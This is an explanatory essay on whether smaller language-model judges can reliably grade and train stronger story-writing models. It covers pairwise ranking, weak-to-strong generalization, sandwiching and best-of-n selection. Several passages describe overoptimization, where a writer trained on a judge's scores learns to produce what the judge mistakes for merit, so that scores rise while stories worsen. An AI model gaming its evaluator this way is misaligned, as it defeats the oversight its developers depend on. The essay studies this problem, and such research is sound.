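# Whether weaker model judges can supervise stronger creative writers

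## What it means for a weaker model to judge a stronger writer

Language models now write short stories, and other language models, called judges, grade them. A judge either scores a single story or picks the better of two. Developers use these verdicts to rank the writing models on public leaderboards and to train them. Fiction has no answer key, so nobody can look up whether a judge was right. This matters little while the writer is weak, because nearly any reader can spot an incoherent story, but it becomes a more serious problem once the writer is better than its judge.

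Suppose a small model writes flat stories, in which characters announce their feelings and the last paragraph explains the theme. It has to choose between two stories by a much better writer, both about a lighthouse keeper's last night before a machine takes over the lamp. In the first, the keeper climbs the stairs and remembers forty years of storms, in careful and moving prose. In the second, he writes a manual for the machine, and the instructions drift towards things no machine will need, such as which gull to feed. The small model could have written neither story. Suppose also that most experienced readers would pick the second. If the small model picks the first, and makes the same kind of choice in thousands of similar pairs, a leaderboard based on its choices will put the wrong writer on top, or a training run that uses them will push the writer towards stories like the first.

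### How a verdict becomes a rank or a reward

Most rankings of fiction use pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees a prompt and two stories written for it, and answers A or B. Model judges tend to favour a story because of its position on the page, so careful experimenters ask twice with the order swapped. They then fit a rating to each writer, often on the Elo scale. A writer who leads another by $D$ Elo points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of their comparisons, which is 50% for equal ratings, about 76% for a lead of 200 points and about 91% for 400. EQ-Bench, a family of public leaderboards that includes one for creative writing, computes Elo scores from a model's pairwise verdicts. The judge for its emotional-intelligence test is Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, so any stronger model in that ranking is judged by a weaker one. A judge's random errors mostly shrink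 the rating gaps between writers without changing their order, but a consistent preference, such as one for explained endings, changes the order however many comparisons are collected.

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdicts to train the writer. The writer produces a batch of stories for one prompt, the judge gives each a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the writer to make stories with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less. The cycle then repeats with new stories. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model this way to write 1,000-word stories. The judge can be a general chat model with a grading prompt or a reward model trained on preference data. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, trained some of their reward models on pairwise data. Such a model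 gives each story a reward $r$, and its training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is large when the story readers rejected gets the higher reward, and it shrinks as the chosen story's reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

Preference optimization doesn't need a numerical score. The writer produces two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes that story more probable and the other less probable, relative to a frozen reference model that keeps the writer from changing too much. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online direct preference optimization, in which the current writer produces new stories at each training step. The writer produced two stories per prompt, the judge read them in both orders, and the program discarded the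 pair if the judge picked a different story each time.

A biased judge can do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, which only records its errors. Training moves the writer towards whatever the judge overrates, and this can end in overoptimization, where the judge's scores keep rising as the stories get worse.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

The literature uses "weaker" in different senses. A weaker judge may write worse stories than the writer, judge stories less accurately than the writer would, or have fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

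Experiments mostly measure a model's strength by its parameter count, which is easy to read off the model's name. Raychev and colleagues, for instance, paired judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with writers of 0.6 to 8 billion. A judge's accuracy takes more work to measure. An experimenter collects a fixed set of story pairs, finds some authority on which story in each pair is better, and counts how often the judge agrees. The share of agreements is called static accuracy because the pairs stay fixed, whereas a writer's stories change during training.

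The judge's own writing ability is the hardest to measure. Ability is easier to compare outside fiction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses code and logic problems, lists the share of problems each model solves alone for every pairing, and the judge always solves fewer. Stories have no solve rate, so showing that a judge writes worse than the model it grades requires someone to grade stories by both, and grading stories is the problem the judge was meant to solve.

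Training can change a judge's accuracy without changing its size. In work by Raychev and colleagues, a judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the experiment's reference on 60% of pairs before training and 83% after.

It is less settled whether models that write better also judge better. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and again by the accuracy of their verdicts, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the standard for both. The two rankings nearly matched on technical prompts (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched fairly well on more open-ended ones (0.84). But the researchers had first discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. This filter removed more than half of the comparisons in both sets, and without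 it the correlation fell significantly. Many of the discarded comparisons were probably between answers of similar quality, as two good stories by the same writer are likely to be.

When answers can be right or wrong, a model's accuracy at a task also appears strongly linked to its accuracy at judging that task. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations between the two of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.7 in general knowledge and 0.9 in code. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds only a weak link under ordinary evaluation, but a much stronger one when the model uses its own answer as a reference for judging.

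*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), an experiment with very short stories, provides more direct evidence for fiction. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the models write more predictable stories. When the same models judged stories, it barely shifted their choices towards predictable ones.

Even a perfect correlation between writing and judging ability would not settle the case of the lighthouse keeper, because it would show only that models rank in the same order on both. The worst writer of fifteen models would also be the worst judge, but it might still pick the better of two excellent stories nine times in ten, or barely more often than chance. Liu and colleagues note that their measure compares models with one another, so it can be high even when individual models judge much worse than they write.

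### What stands in for true quality

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the reference evaluator, whose judgments are treated as correct. Experiments on fiction use readers' votes, expert writers or a stronger model for this role.

The largest collection of votes here is the LitBench dataset. Fein and colleagues took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt and others upvote the ones they like. They kept a pair only if both stories had at least ten upvotes and the counts differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it could not have won through longer exposure. Longer stories still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

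Forum votes are plentiful and come from people, but they measure something narrower than quality. Voters did not have to read both stories in a pair and choose between them. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had a surprise twist or a good joke, as one might expect on a forum built on short prompts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats upvotes as only one signal about fiction, separate from a guest editor's annual list, a publisher's acceptance or market success. The stories in LitBench were written by people on a forum, so a judge's agreement with the forum's votes is weak evidence of how well it would judge stories better than any the forum produces.

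Expert writers and general readers can prefer different texts, so a judge that agreed perfectly with the experts would often disagree with general readers, and vice versa. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) showed excerpts by human writers and by prompted models to 28 readers trained in master's programmes in creative writing and to 516 college-educated general readers. On writing quality, the trained readers favoured the human text by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI text by odds of about 1.8 to one.

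The trained readers agreed moderately with one another, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, while the general readers scored 0.08. The gap between the groups also depends on the text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts chose human prose over prompted AI prose in 82.7% of comparisons, and the gap between them and lay readers was 38.7 percentage points. It shrank to 6.7 points when the AI text came from models fine-tuned on the books of the author they had to imitate. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews six earlier comparisons of human and machine writing. AI did better than humans in the two studies that used average readers and worse in the two that used literary experts.

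Experts are also scarce, and the usual way of filtering their labels removes the hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes an expert benchmark for which 11 professional evaluators trained together for eight hours, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it also drops the pairs on which good readers disagree, and those become more common as writers improve.

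A stronger model has a practical advantage over both groups of people because it can grade any new story at any point in a training run. Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1 as their expert and found that its repeated grades for the same text had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reference model on the LitBench votes to stand in for readers. It agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time, but those votes covered only stories by people. The experiment then used it on stories by a model in training, where its agreement with readers is unknown. The reference and the smaller judges also came from the same model family, Qwen3, so they may share preferences that no reader has. This approach doesn't work for the strongest writer, because no stronger model exists to grade its stories.

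### Weak-to-strong supervision

The general problem is older than the work on fiction. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) addresses the worry that people will one day have to supervise models much more capable than themselves. Nobody could test that directly, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

Their design has three steps. First they train a small model on correct labels and record its accuracy, the weak performance. Next the small model labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and a large model trains on those labels; its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally the same large model trains on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the weak performance to the ceiling that the large model covers with only weak labels to learn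 from. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose a small judge agrees with readers on 60% of story pairs. A large model reaches 80% when trained on the readers' own choices and 65% when trained on the small judge's labels. Training on the judge's labels therefore recovers 5 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 25%.

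The large model might recover none of the gap, since it could just learn to copy the small one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because, they argued, a large model has already learned most of the relevant abilities from its training text, and the supervisor only has to draw them out. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% with an added training term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

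Weak supervision worked worst on the task closest to judging stories, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors.

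This is limited evidence about fiction for two reasons. First, the large model in that task was learning to judge, and Burns and colleagues left out the step in which a judge's scores train a writer. Second, they note that their large models had already been trained on plenty of human-level text, which may make human-level ability artificially easy to draw out. In fiction, the same would apply to ability up to the level of the stories in the training data, but perhaps not beyond it.

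Later studies kept the measure's name but changed its starting point. Burns and colleagues count from the supervisor's own performance. Ye and Benton count from the writer's score before training up to the score it reaches when it trains directly on the expert's grades, a gap of 39 points for stories. The choice matters a lot when the writer starts out ahead of its judge. Suppose an expert gives the judge's own stories 40 points and the writer's stories 60, and the writer reaches 65 by training on the judge's verdicts and 80 by training on the expert's. Training on the judge's verdicts then recovers 62.5% of the gap (25 of 40 points) if we count from the judge's level, but 25% (5 of 20 points) if we count from the writer's starting score. The second figure is fairer because the first credits the judge with a lead the writer already had.

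### Sandwiching

Any such experiment needs somebody who can tell whether the supervision worked. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who could not do the task reliably themselves, use the method under test to try to get good work out of the model. Experts check the result only at the end. If they helped earlier, the experiment would no longer imitate a situation in which no expert exists.

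Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, where an answer key could replace the experts. People who could chat with an unreliable model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. In each of the two tasks, the team left out one participant who did better without help than the model did, since sandwiching requires a supervisor who is less capable than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who commission software but cannot program, and measures a method by how far its results fall short of those achieved with expert supervision.

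For stories, models can fill all the roles. In Ye and Benton's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 plays the expert, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B is both the writer and the judge. Training the writer on the small judge's scores alone recovered 8% of the gap, or roughly 3 of the 39 points. Even this result depended partly on the expert, because the researchers used Opus 4.1 to find the point at which the stories stopped improving. Their more successful methods also feed the expert's comments back to the judge, so they instead test how little expert attention is enough. The judge and the writer also start as the same model, so the judge becomes the weaker one only if training succeeds.

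### Three views

One view is that judging is easier than writing, so a weaker model can recognise the better of two stories even if it could have written neither. Another is that a judge cannot reward a quality it cannot detect, so a writer trained on its judgments will stop improving near the judge's limit, or get worse while its scores rise. A third is that what a judge learned from matters more than its strength. In LitBench, for example, small judges trained on readers' votes agreed with readers on 78% of pairs of stories, against 73% for the best large model without that training.

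## The case that judging writing is easier than producing it

An editor can correctly tell a novelist that the last chapter explains too much without being able to write a better one. If a small model relates to a large one roughly as an editor does to a novelist, it has a fair chance of picking the lighthouse keeper's manual over his memories.

The argument has four steps. People can recognise good prose that they could not write themselves. This is because comparing two finished texts takes less skill than composing one. The judge may still be wrong quite often, but it only has to be right more often than not, because small advantages add up when it selects among many stories. It also doesn't have to teach the writer anything, since the stronger writer already has the ability and the judge only has to pick the stories that show it.

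### Recognising prose one could not write

Psychologists noticed a gap between people's ability to judge and their ability to produce long before language models existed. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) quotes Perkins's 1981 remark that for most people "critical abilities are more advanced than productive abilities". Johnson-Laird later called this the central paradox of creativity.

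The consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, offers a way to test the idea. Experts in a field independently rate a set of works for creativity, using their own sense of the word and comparing the works with one another instead of with an outside standard. The technique treats their combined rating as the best available measure of creativity. Researchers can then have non-experts rate the same works and see how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

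*Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) recounts mixed results from Amabile's own studies. Poets' ratings of cinquains, a five-line verse form, correlated at 0.80 with those of five educated non-poets. Expert and non-expert ratings of children's drawings correlated at 0.69, but artists' and psychologists' ratings of collages by 22 girls correlated at only 0.44. The result for poems is the most encouraging but also the hardest to interpret, because poets rarely write cinquains, which are mostly a classroom exercise. The poets may therefore have had little relevant expertise that the non-poets lacked.

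Later studies used more works and more raters. Kaufman, Baer and their colleagues asked 205 college students to write a three-line science-fiction poem in ten minutes, then had ten published poets and 106 other students rate the poems. The two groups barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.22. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, repeated the design with 203 very short stories, also written in ten minutes, and ten professional writers as the experts, and found a correlation of 0.71. They suggest that the students' ratings were closer to the experts' for stories because more of the students read fiction than poetry.

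So the claim holds up better for fiction than for verse, but the 0.71 overstates how closely an individual reader agrees with the writers, because it comes from averaging 106 people. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) drew random groups of ten students from the same data and found that their ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.56 on average, with a range of 0.22 to 0.76. Groups of ten students had an average reliability of 0.53, against 0.92 for the ten writers. The standard formulas for averaging raters then put a typical single student's correlation lower still, at about 0.24 with the writers on stories and about 0.08 with the poets on poems.

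The best human evidence for the optimistic view comes from people who are neither novices nor experts. The 2013 study gave the stories to 41 people who had some connection to the subject but were not established writers: English teachers, two groups of trainee teachers, and students who did research on creativity. Their combined ratings correlated with those of the professional writers at 0.89. The creativity students alone reached 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the future English teachers. Kaufman and Baer also report that gifted high-school writers agreed with experts at 0.78 on poems and 0.77 on stories. People can evidently learn to judge short fiction much as professionals do without being able to write it professionally, though experience reading and assessing such work seems to help a great deal.

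Students wrote the poems and stories in ten minutes for a psychology experiment, and the novice raters were students too, so few of the texts can have been beyond the raters' own ability. The argument from recognition is about prose better than the judge could write, so testing it requires a different set of texts.

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set, collected earlier by Lamb and colleagues. It has 90 poems: 30 from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay contributors five or ten dollars, and 30 from a beginners' forum, chosen from poems that had received no positive feedback. Non-experts' ratings of quality correlated with this order at −0.33, meaning they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Of the nine qualities they rated, only novelty had a clear positive correlation with the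 order, at 0.38. If the magazines' editors were right, these readers failed to recognise good poems, and they erred so consistently that selecting poems by their ratings would have lowered the quality.

The language models did much better. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, ranked the poems in sets of 15, and its average rankings for quality correlated with the publication order at 0.87. GPT-4o reached 0.82 or slightly less, depending on the scoring. These results seem to strongly support the idea that a model can recognise verse it would struggle to write. But all the poems date from 2015 or earlier, so the models may have seen some of them in training, along with some sign of where they appeared. Most of the models' accuracy also came from the bottom of the scale. With 15 points for first place and 1 for last, Claude gave poems from *Poetry* an average of 11.7, those from the smaller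 magazines 9.1 and the beginners' poems 3.3. It separated bad poems from competent ones much more sharply than competent from excellent, and the second distinction is the one a judge of a strong writer needs to make.

A direct comparison of people and models on fiction counts against the view that judging writing is easier than producing it. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) had 60 people and 60 models write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They removed stories of unsuitable length, which left 431. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience rated them all as experts. Another 96 people, who were not experts, rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story, and three models (versions of Claude, Gemini and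 GPT-4) rated the whole set.

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the AI stories on a five-point scale. The non-experts preferred the AI stories by 1.19 points, and the model judges preferred them by 1.85. The paper gives no correlation between the groups, but its regression shows which measurable features went with high ratings. Experts favoured stories that differed in content from the others written from the same prompt words. Non-experts and models rated such stories lower and favoured stories with a larger number of different words. The model judges agreed closely with one another, so if the experts were right, asking several of them would have given the same wrong answer with more confidence.

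The experts may have been partly wrong. There were only two of them, neither a professional writer. They correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, so they may have marked some stories down just because they could tell a model wrote them. They had also read all 431 stories, so they would notice and tire of repeated phrases such as "in the heart of the", which appeared 33 times in the AI stories. Each non-expert read about 14 stories, and a model that rates each story in a separate prompt cannot detect repetition across stories. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how much each group had read rather than what it could perceive. If so, showing weak judges more stories might improve their ratings, and that is easier than improving their taste.

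### Comparing and composing

Judging should take less skill than writing because a writer has to find a good story among an enormous number of possible ones, most of them bad, whereas a judge is given two candidates to compare. The usual analogy is a puzzle such as sudoku, where even someone who would need an hour to complete a grid can check a completed one in a minute.

For language models, theory supports the analogy to some extent. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) points out that finding a model's most likely response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it quickly for every prompt. Yet the model can easily compute how likely a given response is. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a more directly relevant result about reward models that score a response by how much more probable training has made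 it. Such a model can score correct responses above incorrect ones even if training raised the probability of the correct ones by no more than a constant factor. For example, if the original model answered correctly once in a million attempts, the trained model might do so only three times in a million, too rarely to be a useful source of answers, and still tell right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers call the measured difference the generation-verification gap. A model generates several responses, a verifier favours some of them, and the gap is how much better the favoured responses are than the average response. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it for any pair of generator and verifier, including a model that verifies its own work, and predicts that it will be positive wherever verifying is easier than generating. Verifying isn't easier on every task. Earlier work discussed in *The Future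 of Facts* (2026) found no gap on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

Most of this research uses tasks with known answers. The theorem about reward models is about correct responses, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports results on multiple-choice exam questions. Someone who is bad at sudoku can still check a solution by following a procedure, but no such procedure exists for judging the lighthouse stories. To prefer the manual, a judge has to notice that the line about the gull is about loneliness, which may take much of the same understanding as thinking of the line.

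Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They define the gap as a model's self-verification ability, the expected quality of the story it picks from $N$ of its own, minus its generative ability, the expected quality of a single story. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote $N$ stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared this story with five others that the researchers had set aside for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons from $N=2$ onwards. Their win rate rose with $N$, and it was higher for the larger model at every $N$.

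So the gap also appears in tasks without an answer key, at least if GPT-5.2 is a reliable judge of short fiction. But a positive gap means only that a model chooses among its own stories better than chance, which is a weaker finding than the name suggests. It doesn't show that the model judges well, or that it is better at judging than at writing. Each model also judged only its own stories, so the results don't show how well the smaller model would judge the larger one's. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more from its own choices than the 4-billion-parameter model did, which hints that judging improves with size too.

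### How small advantages add up

Better than random may be enough, though, and this is where the optimistic view is at its most persuasive. Suppose a writer produces $n$ stories for a prompt and the judge keeps the one it scores highest, a method known as best-of-$n$. Let $P$ be the judge's score and $G$ the true quality, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over this writer's stories for this prompt. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, we can write

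$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is the part of quality that the judge's score carries no information about. The judge picks by $P$ alone, so among the chosen stories $Z$ is still zero on average. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = r \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_n)]$$

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) give this proof in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, along with a simulation that matches its result to about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

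Now take a poor judge, with $r = 0.3$. Under the same assumptions it picks the better of two random stories only about 60% of the time. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so with 16 stories to choose from, the judge raises expected quality by 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations. A story at that level is better than roughly 70% of what the writer produces. The same calculation for other judges and other numbers of stories gives these gains, in standard deviations:

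| Correlation of judge's score with quality | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 1.0 (perfect judge) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Even a single student reader from the rating studies, with $r = 0.24$ on stories, would gain 0.42 standard deviations by choosing from $n = 16$ samples. On poems, where the reader's $r$ is 0.08, the gain would be only 0.14. More samples can make up for a bad judge, but it takes a great many. A perfect judge gains 1.03 standard deviations by choosing from 4 stories, while a judge with $r = 0.3$ needs about 2,000 stories to gain as much.

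Training can repeat the selection. If each round raised the writer's average by half a standard deviation, and the spread of its stories and the judge's correlation stayed the same, then after ten rounds its average story would be better than the best of a million by the original writer, even if the judge had not improved.

However, the result depends on what one assumes about $r$. The formula holds only if the stories are independent and the relation between score and quality is as strong among excellent stories as among mediocre ones. The second assumption can fail when selection is strong. Reddy M and Karmakar tested the prediction on programs, which they could run to see whether they worked, and found that verifiers did sometimes worse and sometimes better than predicted. They measured what a verifier's choices achieved as a share of what a perfect verifier would have achieved. In an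 artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 reached only 32% with 4,096 candidates. Language models that judged real code had a correlation of just 0.12 but reached 74% with 32 candidates, because they were good at picking out the top programs even though their scores were a poor guide overall. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the formula is dependable only in predicting that better judges get more out of selection.

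The formula also assumes that $r$ is the correlation among stories by one writer for one prompt, but experimenters usually measure a judge on a mixture of good and bad texts, which are easier to tell apart. Kaufman and colleagues similarly note that human novices will probably match experts better when the works range from very poor to very good. Suppose a judge has $r = 0.3$ on a mixed collection, and a strong writer's stories vary only a third as much in quality. If the judge's scores stay as noisy as before, its correlation on the strong writer's stories falls to about 0.1. Best-of-16 then gains 0.18 standard deviations instead of 0.53, and each standard deviation is a third of the size, so the absolute gain falls by almost nine-tenths.

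*Mind the Gap* describes the extreme case of a generator that is already right 99% of the time. Even a perfect verifier can add only one percentage point, and the few remaining errors are likely to be so subtle that only a very strong verifier can find them. Stories have no maximum score, so a great writer's best story may be far better than its average one, but weak readers would probably miss the differences between them.

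### Ability the writer already has

The last step explains how a judge could improve a writer that is better than itself. A teacher who has to demonstrate good writing can only teach up to their own level, but a judge doesn't have to demonstrate anything. Perhaps the writer comes up with something like the keeper's manual once in fifty attempts, and otherwise writes about memories and storms. The judge adds only a preference for one story over another, which is almost no information. The writer supplies everything else, including the skill to write such a story again. Burns and colleagues relied on the same idea when they hoped that a small supervisor could draw out what a large model had already learned.

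*Self-Improvement in Language Models* uses the term "sharpening" for training a model on its own assessments of its responses. It argues that a model holds knowledge that rarely shows in its ordinary output, and that this training concentrates its output on the better responses. The account was developed with correct answers in mind, and some of its measures of quality transfer badly to fiction, including the probability the model gives to a response. The most probable answer to an arithmetic problem is often right, but the most probable story about a lighthouse keeper is likely to be clichéd.

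With a different measure, sharpening does seem to work on stories. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, which compared pairs of stories one criterion at a time. They used no human feedback or stronger teacher. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The original model must have been able to write better stories than it usually did, and to pick them out often enough. As the writer improved, the judge also became the weaker of the two, but only by as much as the writer had gained from training.

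This result cannot show how far the method goes. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and its writing probably had many easily noticed faults to fix. Selection also needs variety. *Mind the Gap* observes that a model that always gives its single most likely response cannot improve this way, because there is nothing to choose between. More generally, no judge can select for a quality that never appears in the writer's samples.

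A strong writer has more than one ability that a judge could reward. A model that can write the manual can also write the moving version, and can make it more moving each time the judge rewards that. Which of the two it learns to produce depends on whether the judge still prefers the better story among stories this good.

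## The case that a judge cannot reward quality it does not perceive

Suppose the writer produces the keeper's manual, and the judge reads the line about the gull as just another instruction. The story has little plot and nobody in it states a feeling, so the judge gives it a middling score. Training on that score does not make such stories more common, however good they are.

The pessimistic argument starts from cases like this and has two steps. First, readers below a certain level cannot see some of the things that make a story good, such as an ambiguity the story has earned, a last scene that echoes the first, or a feeling deliberately left unstated, so a judge at that level does not reward them. Second, a strong writer trained on the judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge mistakes for merit. Those mistakes may be rare and harmless on ordinary stories, but they become common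 as the writer learns to produce the stories that trigger them.

### Merits a reader can miss

A reader has to remember the first scene to notice that the last one echoes it. They have to find both interpretations of an ambiguous ending to see that the ambiguity is earned, and a reader who finds neither will just think the ending is vague. Restraint is even harder to recognise, because the reader has to imagine the sentence the writer left out and realise that it would have spoiled the scene. In each case, a weak reader may mistake the merit for a lack of skill.

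*Probabilistische Intuition* (Bajohr, 2026) describes an extreme example. In a 1978 panel of the comic strip *Nancy*, a boy who seems to have a new job in a fishing-tackle shop holds up a bait tin and says, in a heavy Bronx accent, "They pay me in woims". A 2023 blog post, written largely or entirely by a language model, speculates at length about what "woims" could be. It suggests a Reddit in-joke or a blend of "warm" and "coins", and cites Umberto Eco on ambiguity, but never identifies the word as "worms". A judge like this could assess the panel fluently without knowing that it contained a joke. Current models would probably get this joke, but a strong writer's effects are harder to spot.

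Human readers miss quality too. The blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* responds to a New York Times quiz comparing human and AI excerpts, and to a friend who found the human ones uncompelling. It argues that a technical examination shows substantially more skill in the human prose. That may be right, but a defender of any text can say that its critics have missed something. A claim that some readers can't see a real merit needs support from a reference evaluator, such as experts who independently pick out the same stories.

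A merit the judge cannot see may still become more common in training, depending on what comes with it. Suppose training raises the judge's score $S$ while keeping the writer close to its starting model. In the ideal case, the trained writer produces a story $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda S(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the training. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average of any other quality $m$ begins to change at a rate equal to the covariance of $m$ and $S$ among the stories the writer already produces. An unseen merit therefore spreads if it tends to appear in stories the judge likes for other reasons, such as careful sentences. If it has no connection with the score, its frequency stays the same. If it competes with something the judge likes, training removes it.

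Restraint probably competes with qualities the judge rewards. Suppose 10% of the writer's lighthouse stories leave the ending unexplained, and the judge scores explained endings slightly higher, with everything else equal. As training gets stronger, $\lambda$ times this score difference grows. When the product reaches 1, only about 4% of the stories leave the ending unexplained, and when it reaches 3, about 0.5% do.

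### Producing without understanding

The comparison with editors relies on the fact that people usually learn to understand good work before they can produce it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) argues that language models may not develop in this order. Developers train models directly to reproduce expert-like text, so models can become better at producing such text than at understanding it.

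"The Generative AI Paradox" tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can recognize correct answers as well as they can write them. The models wrote answers to tasks and separately tried to pick the right answer from a list. Crowd workers also did the picking, and they judged whether the answers written by models and by people were correct. The 13 datasets covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and everyday reasoning. On 10 of them, at least one of the two models was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right one.

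When asked to pick the right summary of an article, GPT-4 succeeded every time if the alternatives were off the subject, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate with both kinds. A judge of fiction faces a similar change as the writer improves, because the worse of two stories no longer has an obvious fault.

In the second test, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends building a house spent years "sketching designs", but then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed, without checking, that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

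These results weaken the analogy with human editors more than they weaken the case for model judges. The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as a model would understand more than the model does, which is compatible with the model judging better than it writes. GPT-4's skill at picking answers also followed its skill at producing them less closely than it did in people. This gives both sides some support, since a model that writes well may judge poorly and one that writes badly may judge well. The models are also old, and the tests had right answers.

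### Judging a question one cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model can judge an answer it could not have given. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions and their correct answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer.

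The researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly | Questions it had answered wrongly, with an expert's answer to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
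| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Agreement fell on questions that a judge got wrong mainly because the judge lacked the answer, since an expert's answer restored it. Such questions are probably also harder in general, but that cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o did worse, at 0.16, when it could consult its own wrong answer. All the judges except Phi 4 did somewhat better than chance even on questions they had failed, so using them for selection would still have helped a little.

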